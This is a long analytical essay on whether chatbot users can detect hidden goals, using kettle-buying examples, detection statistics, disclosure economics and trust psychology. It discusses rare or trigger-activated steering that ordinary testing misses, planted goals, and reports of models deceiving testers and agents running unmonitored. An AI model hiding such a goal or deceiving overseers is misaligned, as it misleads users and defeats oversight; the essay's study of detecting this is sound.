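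In the same way, a buyer might not notice that a chatbot had steered her purchase. The kettle it recommends boils water, so she counts the advice as good, although an equally good kettle cost £15 less. Even after several such purchases, her record of the chatbot's performance would not show that a company's goal had cost her money.

Reliability can also lapse. Véliz and colleagues point out that doctors used aspirin for years without understanding it. This precedent offers only limited support for relying on opaque systems, because aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information, and how they work depends on people's decisions. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone could fully review the old version. Past performance is therefore weaker evidence of future reliability for a chatbot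 than for aspirin.

### Human minds are opaque too

Another reply is that people routinely accept opacity in each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that no human decision-maker meets. A loan officer may form a view of an applicant within seconds, partly from the applicant's clothes, and later sincerely give other reasons. Judges, who have to explain their rulings, seem as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors are.

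People can even defend decisions they never made. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

If being unable to see how a decision was made were enough to justify suspicion, we would have to suspect every doctor and bank manager of hidden aims. This comparison counts against the third premise. It is weaker support for trusting chatbots as much as we trust people, because Zerilli and colleagues were arguing about what explanations we should require of decision-making software. When they compare human and machine biases, they explicitly exclude tools designed to do harm.

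One difference between people and chatbots that bears on hidden goals is that people share a nature. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes are stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe. AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different instructions. A buyer has a fair idea of what might tempt a shop assistant, such as a commission or a wish to go home early, but no comparable sense of what training might have produced in a model. Hill also imagines an AI that would turn the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do. That example assumes that the hidden processes are dangerous, which is what a suspicious person needs to show. His point about predictability is sounder, but it only makes the buyer more uncertain.

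Peters argues that people who explain a decision often feel committed to the explanation and act accordingly afterwards, which makes them easier to predict. A shop assistant who has told a customer that she recommends kettles for their quietness will find it awkward to recommend a noisy one next. Peters contrasts this with programs that explain another system's decisions by varying its inputs and observing how the output changes. Such a program might report that a patient's sneezing and headache led the system to diagnose flu, but the report doesn't constrain the system's next diagnosis. A chatbot differs somewhat because its earlier reasons remain in the conversation and influence what it writes next, but the next customer usually starts a new conversation without them.

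Unlike a model, people also face sanctions such as dismissal, fines or prison. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need sanctions because they have no motives that could lead them astray. This is a fair answer for software that merely makes mistakes, but it assumes that the software has no goal of its own, which is in dispute here. It also leaves out the company, which has motives and which courts can punish.

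The last difference is that people mostly fail separately. Suppose one shop assistant in 20 secretly takes money from a manufacturer. A buyer who asks three assistants in unconnected shops has only a 1 in 8,000 chance (20 × 20 × 20) of getting three paid-for opinions. If she asks the same chatbot three times, she may get the same slant each time, and so may millions of other people. Zerilli and colleagues answer the general worry about scale by noting that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and they conclude that high stakes call for strict standards whoever is deciding. That seems right, but the buyer still can't get an independent second opinion from the same chatbot. Correlated answers would make a hidden goal more harmful if it existed, though they don't make it more likely that one exists.

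### What a clean record leaves open

The most serious problem for reliabilism is that a reliable system gives trustworthy results only "most of the time", and a hidden goal may affect only the rest. A chatbot that answers 98% of questions correctly gets 200 wrong in every 10,000. If it also steers its user in one other answer, the number of untrustworthy answers rises to 201, and no ordinary test of accuracy would detect the difference.

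An individual user is unlikely to notice it either. If the steering occurs at random in 1 conversation in 10,000, someone who has had 500 conversations with the chatbot has about a 5% chance of having encountered it at least once (1 − 0.9999^500).

We can also use the calculation in reverse to estimate how common the steering could still be if all 500 conversations were clean. If steering occurs at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time, so we set this chance equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

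By the rule of three, after *n* trials without an event, we can say with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500 conversations the limit is 0.6%, or 1 in 167, which is 60 times the rate in the example. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were 0.6% or higher, 500 conversations without an event would occur at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%.

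| Conversations | Upper limit on the rate if all were clean (95% confidence) | Chance of meeting a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

At ten conversations a day, reaching the last row would take more than eight years, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then.

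A clean record is good evidence against a hidden goal that often affects a chatbot's behaviour, but almost no evidence against one that rarely does. If the chatbot steered people in 1 conversation in 50, a user would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of having 500 conversations without being steered. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the chatbot steers people in 1 conversation in 10,000 should still see about a 9.6% chance after 500 clean conversations.

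Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the user would recognise steering and that it occurs at random. A company's goal would more likely appear when there was something to sell. If only 20 of the 500 conversations were about purchases, the limit for those is 14%, and she learns very little from the other 480. The trigger can also be more unusual. Koskinen describes how Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that made image-recognition programs report a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in the picture. No number of correct answers on ordinary photographs would have revealed this flaw, because none of those photographs contained the patch. The flaw was not a goal, but someone tampering with a system could plant a goal that only a similar trigger would activate.

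Opacity does matter when judging a system by its record. If a kettle has switched itself off all 500 times its owner has boiled it, that record alone shows only that the switch fails less than 0.6% of the time. But she can also open the kettle and find a metal strip that bends in the steam and cuts off the current, and she can see that nothing inside could respond to the date or to who is holding it. Because she understands the mechanism, she can predict how the kettle will behave in situations she has never tested. With an opaque system, she has only the record. The same arithmetic applies to a shop assistant who has been honest 500 times, though a customer can also draw on what she knows about people.

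None of this makes rare steering likely. A record that cannot rule it out would look the same if it never happened. Its rarity also makes it harmless for many purposes. If a steered purchase costs the buyer £20 and happens once in 10,000 conversations, it costs her a fifth of a penny per conversation on average. A goal that rarely acts seriously threatens her only if it can do great damage on a single occasion, or if it acts on exactly the occasions that matter most.

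Rare behaviour is easier to detect for anyone who can see many users' conversations. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 of them would appear about 1,000 times. Each of those thousand users would see a single odd reply and have little reason to think it was more than a mistake, but the company could look for a pattern across all of them. Specialist auditors can also run far more tests than one person could.

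### When to withhold deference

If a system has a good record but we can't rule out that it rarely steers its users, how much weight should its answers get? *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers systems that know a subject better than their users do. According to one view, preemptionism, such a system's answer should entirely replace the user's own reasons, because if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's judgment will only reduce accuracy.

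Lange thinks that opacity makes complete deference especially risky. Besides sounding just as sure when it is wrong, a system with an impressive record can persuade people that it has already taken account of everything they know. He prefers to treat its answer as a strong reason, to be weighed along with the user's other reasons. By default the user defers to a system with an established advantage, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

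- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- Evidence suggests that it is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first of these grounds applies to the kettle buyer if the chatbot has proved reliable only on other subjects. The third applies if independent product testers recommend another kettle, and the fourth applies if she has weak wrists and never mentioned it. She can set the recommendation aside on any of these grounds without supposing that anyone is steering her.

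Lange argues that a system has to demonstrate its reliability before anyone owes it deference, and that opaque training data can prevent it from doing so. He thinks few current systems qualify, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. What he calls justified mistrust is a refusal to defer, and it involves no belief about the system's aims. He also mentions, as an attraction of deferring to AI, that it works without the economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest. This may be too generous, because a chatbot's owner needs revenue.

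The first two premises of the argument from opacity can therefore still support a weaker conclusion. Someone who cannot rule out a hidden goal should not stake anything important on an answer she cannot independently check. This justifies taking precautions, but it gives her no reason to change her belief about whether the goal exists.

How strict the precautions should be depends on what the system can do. In an example from Wood and Rebera, security services use an opaque program to identify threats, and it flags an unarmed person. An officer checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same program controlled a weapon, it might kill the person before anyone could intervene. The program is equally opaque and equally likely to be wrong in both cases. By the same reasoning, a buyer who lets a chatbot suggest a kettle can be fairly relaxed, but one who lets it spend from her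 bank account should set a limit and approve each payment, even if she thinks a hidden goal is very unlikely.

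## What can be inferred from a company's vested interest, or from its silence?

The motives and choices of the company behind the chatbot might be evidence that it is steering the buyer, even though her inability to see inside it is not. The company has a vested interest, meaning a stake in what she believes or does, if it earns more when she buys one kettle rather than another. *Trust Issues in AI*, a December 2024 essay by Schneier and Sanders, makes this point about the whole industry. It says that a handful of for-profit companies choose the training data, the values and even the questions that the best-known models may answer, "and they decide these things in secret, for their benefit." Few people would deny that these companies want to make money, but it is less clear what that implies about the chatbot's advice on kettles.

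### What a stake does to someone's word

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He says she can use their interests and biases as evidence, along with their arguments, their track records and the views of other experts. If only one of the two has a reason to lie, and she has nothing else to go on, she may put more trust in the disinterested one. That gives her a reason to believe one over the other, but it doesn't show that the interested expert is wrong.

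We can put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose the buyer sees a 20% chance that payments influence the chatbot's kettle advice, and the company then denies it. A company with honest recommendations would issue a denial, say, 95% of the time. A company with slanted ones has every reason to deny it too, and might do so 80% of the time. Since she would probably hear a denial either way, her estimate should fall only to about 17%. If the denial came instead from a former employee with nothing to gain, who would cover for a guilty company only 10% of the time, her estimate should fall below 3%.

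The company's interest therefore makes its denial almost useless as evidence, so the buyer's estimate stays close to the 20% she started with. The denial would raise her estimate only if guilty companies were more likely than innocent ones to issue it.

A company that sells advertising has a motive to slant its recommendations that a charity lacks, so a member of the public can reasonably start by thinking the company more likely to do so. But a motive alone is weak evidence, since most shop assistants could profit from stealing from the till and few do.

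Rejecting what a party says because of its interest risks committing the ad hominem fallacy, which is to dismiss an argument because of who is making it. The circumstantial version cites the arguer's situation, such as a financial stake. The textbook chapter *Failing to Engage* gives the example of someone who rejects an argument because the man who made it runs a large brewing company and would benefit if people accepted the conclusion. His financial stake doesn't affect whether his premises are true or whether they support the conclusion.

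According to Scientific American, Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote several books on fallacies, thought that personal attacks are valid when the facts about the person are relevant to the conclusion. Tom Cruise's membership of the Church of Scientology is irrelevant to whether his film is entertaining, but a firm's income from kettle sales is relevant to whether to take its word about kettles. David Hitchcock, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, adds that doubting something a person has merely asserted isn't an ad hominem reply, because it responds to a statement and not to an argument.

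A chatbot's recommendation usually contains both claims the buyer can check and claims she has to take on trust. She can check that the kettle holds 1.7 litres and costs £30, and once she has, the company's interest is no reason to doubt either figure. But she has only the chatbot's word that it is the best kettle for the money, and she can discount that. The textbook's advice to judge an argument on its merits is still a little too generous to sellers. A seller can argue from true premises and leave out a rival product that costs £15 less, so a seller's interest is a good reason to look for what is missing.

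### How far sponsorship shifts drug trials

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interest changes what studies report. The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. According to Sergio Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

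| Feature of the study | How often industry-sponsored studies had it, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
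| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms, where the interval is too wide to support any claim. To illustrate the efficacy figure, suppose 60 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug. About 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would then favour it. The extra 16 are about a fifth of the favourable sponsored studies. Someone who treated sponsorship as proof that a favourable result was false would also reject the other 60, which is as many as we would expect from independent studies.

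The reviewers attribute the gap to bias that the standard checks don't detect, though some of it may arise because companies pay for trials mainly of products they already have reason to think will work. Sponsored studies were no worse than others at randomly assigning patients to treatments, following them up or reporting all the outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment. A trial can pass all these checks and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. An AI company could likewise test its own chatbot with sound methods but choose questions that make it look good.

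Later evidence points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those funded by industry and others.

The pattern does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgery; five found a link between sponsorship and positive outcomes, and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of supplements in infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). The ratio of about 1.26 is close to Cochrane's figures, and 11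 trials are too few to tell such a difference from chance.

These studies measure how a vested interest affects what companies report about their products. They are not evidence that the pills contain a secret ingredient. They therefore apply most directly to what an AI company publishes about its own chatbot, but also to the chatbot's answers when those answers report on a product whose sale earns the company money. Unlike readers of a medical journal, who can usually see who funded the trial, the kettle buyer may not know that anyone paid.

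### Why silence can give a company away

If the company does not tell the buyer whether anyone paid, she may wonder whether its silence means that someone did. In 1981, two economists worked out when that inference would be justified. One of them, Sanford Grossman, imagines in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since with even three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude for the same reason that there are exactly six.

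Suppose companies sell chatbots whose advice serves users at one of five equally common levels, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Every company can prove its level for free, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If no company discloses its level, customers expect the average, 3. A level-5 company is then paid as if it were average, so it publishes its proof. That lowers the average among the companies still silent, which gives the next company a reason to publish its proof too.

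| Levels still silent | Quality that customers expect of a silent company | What the best silent company gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only level 1 stays silent in the end, so everyone can infer its level from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. Customers assume that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

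Milgrom acknowledges that he has to assume a lot. His customers can verify both the facts about the product and the salesman's claim that "I have reported everything I know", so they always notice when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also works out a version in which customers have time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and customers assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This is closer to how companies present AI models. When a company publishes ten test results out of fifty, a reader can assume that the other forty are less flattering, but not that they are terrible, because any company would have picked its ten best.

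### Companies with nothing to show

A company may also be silent because it has no proof to give. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold facts that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Part of his answer was that investors can't be sure managers have any such facts.

Suppose there are ten chatbot companies, two at each of the five levels, and only one of each pair can prove its level. If all ten are silent, customers assume each is at level 3, the average, so the companies at levels 4 and 5 that have proof will publish it. The remaining eight average about 2.6, so the level-3 company with proof now gains slightly by publishing too. That leaves the five companies without proof, whose levels add up to 15, and the two at levels 1 and 2 that are hiding theirs, whose levels add up to 3. Their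 average is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6. The level-2 company would hurt itself by publishing, so unravelling stops there.

Silence has lowered the expected quality from 3 to about 2.6, whereas in Grossman's world it would have fallen to 1. Of the seven silent companies, only two are hiding anything. How much customers should infer depends heavily on how many companies could have spoken:

| Share of companies with proof | Expected quality of a silent company | Chance that a silent company is at the worst level |
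|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 21% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 29% |
| 90% | 1.7 | 71% |
| All | 1 | 100% |

An AI company can offer more evidence about some suspected hidden goals than others. It can offer the most about the company's own goals, because it knows whether it accepts money for recommendations and could publish the system prompt or let an outside accountant read its contracts. Its staff can't detect a goal that arose in training by inspecting the model's parameters, so the company has very little evidence to offer about one, and it can't prove that nobody has planted a goal. Its failure to prove that the model has no goals of its own is therefore almost no evidence that the model has any. Its silence is stronger evidence if it has tested the model for such goals and won't release the results, because it is then withholding something it knows.

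Disclosure can also cost a company money. Dye sets aside what he calls proprietary information, whose release could alter a firm's future earnings. A system prompt may belong in that category, since rivals could copy it and people trying to tamper with the system could study it for weaknesses. A company might therefore keep even a decent prompt secret. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for refusing to say whether manufacturers pay to appear in the answers. An honest company could answer that in one sentence, so a customer who asks directly and gets no reply can reasonably become more suspicious.

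When quality is too costly to prove, Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a guarantee against a failure buyers can observe. Car buyers can't easily verify how well a factory built a car, but they can see when it breaks down, so they may doubt the quality of a car if its manufacturer won't cover breakdowns. An AI company could similarly promise to compensate anyone who received a recommendation that a manufacturer had paid for. The promise would be less informative than a car warranty because customers can rarely tell when a recommendation has been paid for, and a dishonest company that expected never to be caught could make the promise without expecting to pay any compensation.

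Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people draw these inferences. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted on what they had been told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they received repeated feedback on how they were doing. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from it.

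Chatbot users get little such feedback, because nobody tells them later what the company left out. The finding gives them a reason to ask what a company has not said. It doesn't show that they trust every silent AI company too much, because the senders in the game, like all of Grossman's sellers, had something to reveal, and an AI company may not. A guess of 2.6 about a silent party is too trusting if every party has proof, but it would be correct if only half of them did.

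### Claims that nobody can check

Many claims AI companies make about their aims, such as that they put users first, are impossible to verify. Grossman's argument doesn't apply to such claims. His example is a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a bad doctor can say as easily as a good one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much unverifiable claims can still convey. In its model, an informed sender can make any claim without penalty, and a receiver who knows the sender's interests decides what to do about it. The sender reports only a rough category into which the truth falls. When these reports are as informative as they can be, the receiver does better the more alike their preferences are.

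Suppose the right amount for the buyer to spend on a kettle could be anything from £20 to £120, with every amount equally likely. The chatbot has the right figure, but its owner would like her to spend £10 more, and she knows this. If she took its figures at face value, it would name a figure £10 too high. If she subtracted £10, it would add another £10, so exact figures become useless. Two vague messages can still inform her. The chatbot can say "a basic one will do" when the right amount is below £50 and "get a better one" when it is above. She then spends the middle of the range indicated, £35 or £85. When the right amount is exactly £50, the owner would like her to spend £60, which is midway between £35 and £85, so both messages serve the owner equally well. Below £50 the first message serves the owner better, and above £50 the second does, so she can believe both.

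The chatbot could credibly distinguish three price ranges if the owner wanted only £5 extra, but nothing it said would be informative if the owner wanted £25 extra or more. This fits the two extremes described in the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, where the full truth can come out when the parties want the same thing, and talk achieves nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

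An AI company's interests usually lie in between and vary with the question. It wants users to come back, so it shares their interest in getting a recipe or a train time right, but it may want something different when they are buying something. A user can therefore give a good deal of weight to what the company's chatbot says on one subject and little on another. To adjust correctly, she needs to know which way the company is biased and by how much, as the buyer does in the example, so an interest the company conceals may do more damage than a larger one it discloses.

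Most real claims can't be fully proved, but lying about them carries some risk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two kinds of theory as extremes on a continuum. A company's written statement that no manufacturer pays for placement falls between them, because the company would risk a lawsuit and bad publicity if the statement were false and anyone found out. It deserves more weight than a slogan about putting users first.

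### Critics have interests too

Others besides AI companies have a stake in what the buyer believes. A rival gains customers if she thinks this chatbot is rigged. A campaign group may raise more money when people are alarmed. An auditor whom the company pays would like the next contract, and one who sells tests to worried customers earns more if there is something to worry about. Interests needn't be financial. Schneier and Sanders, who accuse the companies of deciding things for their own benefit, want readers to support publicly funded models.

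The same arithmetic applies to accusations. Suppose a rival would accuse the company 80% of the time if its advice were slanted and 50% of the time if the advice were honest. An accusation should then raise the buyer's estimate of the chance that the advice is slanted from 20% to about 29%. If the rival produces a contract between the company and a kettle manufacturer, the rival's motive hardly matters, because the buyer can judge the contract herself.

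It would be inconsistent to treat the company's interest as decisive and overlook everyone else's. In *Living with Ignorance*, the American philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks whether our situation is hopeless when every expert may be biased or have aims that differ from ours, which he suspects is often the case. An interest that all the parties share can't help the buyer choose between them, so she needs other evidence. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for non-experts who have to judge experts, lists five things to ask about, including relevant interests and biases. The other four are whether the arguments make sense, which experts seem more credible, which side more experts support, and what the track records are.

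Opposed interests can even be useful, because a rival has good reason to publish what the company leaves out, much as opposing lawyers bring out different facts. When a company and its competitor agree on something that only one of them would like to be true, the buyer can trust it more than either party's word alone. The rival's silence is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because outsiders seldom have proof even when there is.

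### When a company warns about its own product

Courts have long given special weight to statements that damage the person making them, reasoning that people rarely tell lies that harm themselves. AI companies often say damaging things about their products, including that a model has deceived its testers or might be dangerous. Some people trust these warnings for the same reason, while others see them as promotion, since a product that could threaten the world must be powerful, and power appeals to customers and investors. A warning can also protect a company from lawsuits, or encourage regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

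Neither reading fits every warning, and the choice between them depends on how likely the company would be to issue that particular warning if it were false. A company that wanted attention might say that its next model may be too capable to release safely, whether or not this was true. If it would say so 60% of the time when the claim was true and 40% of the time when it was false, someone who first thought the claim 20% likely should raise that only to 27%. By contrast, a company would embarrass itself by saying that it forgot to supervise its own system for a month. If it would admit this 30% of the time when it had happened, and falsely claim it 1% of the time when it hadn't, someone who also started at 20% should rise to 88%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

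A single document can contain both self-serving statements and admissions. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long report on the risks of its systems. The report mentioned an internal model somewhat more capable than those on sale, which a company might want people to know. It also described AI agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, which is better explained as an admission. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company had revealed alarming information "that it did not have to disclose". His opinion of the company improved somewhat, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected to hear about all of them.

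The company's decision not to sell its stronger model doesn't settle whether its warnings about capable systems are sincere. The decision could support the warnings, since the company appears to be giving up revenue, but Mowshowitz points out that the model may simply be specialised for internal work.

Mowshowitz's favourable judgement also depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". This is Milgrom's assumption again, and readers of the report could not check it. The trust that could request an outside review had not done so. A company could admit to several minor failures so that people believe what it says about a major one. An admission is good evidence of the failure admitted but much weaker evidence that nothing else is wrong.

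The significance of an admission also depends on whether the hidden goal is the model's or the company's. Most warnings from AI companies are about what a model might do of its own accord, which the companies can present as a hard scientific problem they are working on. A company's own hidden goal is more embarrassing to admit, because the company chose it. Someone who asks an AI system which kettle to buy could read and believe a report on misbehaving models without learning who pays for the recommendations.

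## Do people judge other parties' self-interest accurately?

To decide how much a company's interest should count against its word, the kettle buyer has to estimate how strongly self-interest influences people. Psychologists have compared such estimates with how people behave, or say they would, and found that most people overestimate how selfish strangers are. But when someone with an interest gives them specific advice, people tend to make too little allowance for that interest.

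### What people think moves others

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked people whether they would give blood, with or without payment, and how many others would. Participants expected payment to make more difference to other people than it did. They also overestimated how far people's views on smoking policy depend on whether they smoke. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Brick and colleagues (2021) repeated both studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain, using plans registered in advance, and got the same results. The overestimate was just under 0.6 standard deviations for blood donation and about 0.8 for smoking, conventionally considered medium and large effects in psychology. FORRT's *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, an entry in a public record of replications, counts this as a successful replication.

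Both teams compared estimates with what people said they would do. Someone who says she would give blood for free may never turn up, so the cynical estimates may have been more accurate about actual donations than the comparison suggests.

In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, Heath (1999) asked 74 business students in Chicago to rank eight reasons for doing a job, such as pay, security, learning new things and accomplishing something worthwhile. The students then predicted how classmates, Citibank managers and Citibank customer service staff would rank the same list. An external reward such as pay or security came first for 22% of the students, but 85% predicted that the service staff would put one first. The staff put developing their skills first and pay seventh. Heath offered $10 for accurate predictions, and 12% of the students won it. If they had assumed that everyone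 else was like them, 62% would have won.

The bank's staff were describing themselves, and people may not like to admit how much they care about pay. Heath partly addressed this in a second study, where 47 students also rated how admirable each motive was. The gap remained after he allowed for those ratings. But people may also talk and act as though they care more about material gain than they do. Miller (2001) argues in *The norm of self-interest* that they do so because Western cultures expect people to be self-interested.

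People also expect others to be biased in their own favour. In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad things they had done together. Participants also guessed how the others would divide it, and they expected the others to claim more credit than the others actually claimed. According to PsyBlog's *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, each spouse admitted causing some of the bad events as well as claiming some of the good ones.

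Evidence about lying comes closer to the buyer's worry. *Beliefs versus Reality*, by Martuza and colleagues, combined 31 comparisons of how many participants lied and how many others they thought would lie in the same situation. Across the 8,126 people covered, participants overestimated lying by 13.6 percentage points on average, although about a quarter guessed too low. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, the researchers found that estimates were more inflated when the rewards were real money, perhaps because people who feel tempted to lie assume that others give in.

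### Why suspicion is slow to correct itself

PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes a 2010 experiment in which Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested a possible explanation for why experience doesn't correct people's excessive cynicism about strangers. They gave each of 120 participants €7.50 to keep or hand to a stranger. If handed over, the money grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep it all. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one. Participants thought 52% of the strangers would share the money, but 80% did.

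Some participants learned what a stranger had decided only if they had trusted that stranger, while others learned it every time. The second group's estimate rose to 71%, and its members handed over the money 70% of the time. According to the study's abstract, published by the Association for Psychological Science, offering money for accurate estimates didn't remove the initial pessimism.

A player who hands over €7.50 for a chance of €15 gains on average if more than half of strangers share. If she thinks only 40% share, she will keep her money and never find out that 80% would have shared. Each refusal costs her €4.50 on average, because trusting would have brought in €12. A player who thinks 95% share hands over the money every time, loses it to about one stranger in five, and soon lowers her estimate. Excess suspicion therefore lasts longer than excess trust, because it prevents the experiences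 that would correct it.

Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which reports later work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions another possible explanation, that people underestimate others because wrongly trusting someone is a worse mistake than wrongly distrusting them. Both explanations could be true, and the effect of full feedback supports the first either way. Feedback doesn't help everybody equally, though. In the trust game described in *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, lonelier and more paranoid players trusted even reliable partners less.

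People's behaviour in these games is less suspicious than their beliefs. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer review two early studies in which participants could risk $5 on a stranger. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, but 79% and 90% of strangers returned it. Given those expectations and the odds participants demanded for an equivalent gamble, only about 30% should have taken the risk, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and his co-authors attribute the difference to a social norm against insulting another person's character by withholding trust. They have found this pattern repeatedly, but it is still one team's finding. The pattern resembles the behaviour of chatbot users who distrust AI companies but follow the chatbot's advice anyway, though convenience may explain that better than politeness.

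Cynicism may also last because it looks clever. *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019) reports four studies in which people tended to think cynics were more intelligent. Three further studies, using data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, found that cynics generally did worse on ability tests. Less able people were cynical everywhere, while more able people were cynical mainly where their society gave them reason to be. These are correlations, so they don't show that cynicism makes anyone less able. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that blanket cynicism might protect people who cannot easily tell when someone is deceiving them. Many chatbot users have this difficulty, though vigilance would also protect them.

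### When the betrayal stays invisible

Players in the trust game know when they have lost their money, so they can correct their judgment of the other player. A buyer who overpays for a working kettle may not realize it, and without that feedback can't correct their judgment of the seller in the same way.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 recommendations are slanted, and that a user notices only one in ten of the slanted ones. Suppose also that she counts every other recommendation as honest, and that experience eventually replaces her initial beliefs.

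| User | Share she first thinks honest | Her estimate after 100 recommendations, if slants are obvious | Her estimate if she notices one slant in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 95% | 80% (correct) | 98% |
| Follows none | 40% | 40% | 40% |

When slants are hard to see, the suspicious user stays too suspicious, and the trusting user ends up further from the truth than she began. A more careful user would realise that slanted advice usually looks fine too, so the 98 recommendations that gave no sign of trouble would barely change her opinion. Either way, two people with opposite prejudices about a chatbot could use it for years without coming to agree.

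The laboratory figures may also apply less well to a company whose slant is invisible. Dunning and his co-authors mention that when players' decisions were completely private, people trusted just as often but honoured trust less often. The 80% of strangers who shared their winnings did so in an experiment that someone was recording. A company has less reason to resist a slant its customers can't detect, so a guess that is too cynical about strangers in a laboratory may not be too cynical about the company.

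The buyer can partly recreate the full-feedback condition, because asking a chatbot a question doesn't commit her to following the answer. She can compare its recommendation with an independent product test even when she has decided to buy something else. She will then learn how good the advice was, whether she trusted the chatbot or suspected it. But the comparison won't show why the advice was good or poor. Repeated recommendations of mediocre kettles could result from a company's goal or from out-of-date training text.

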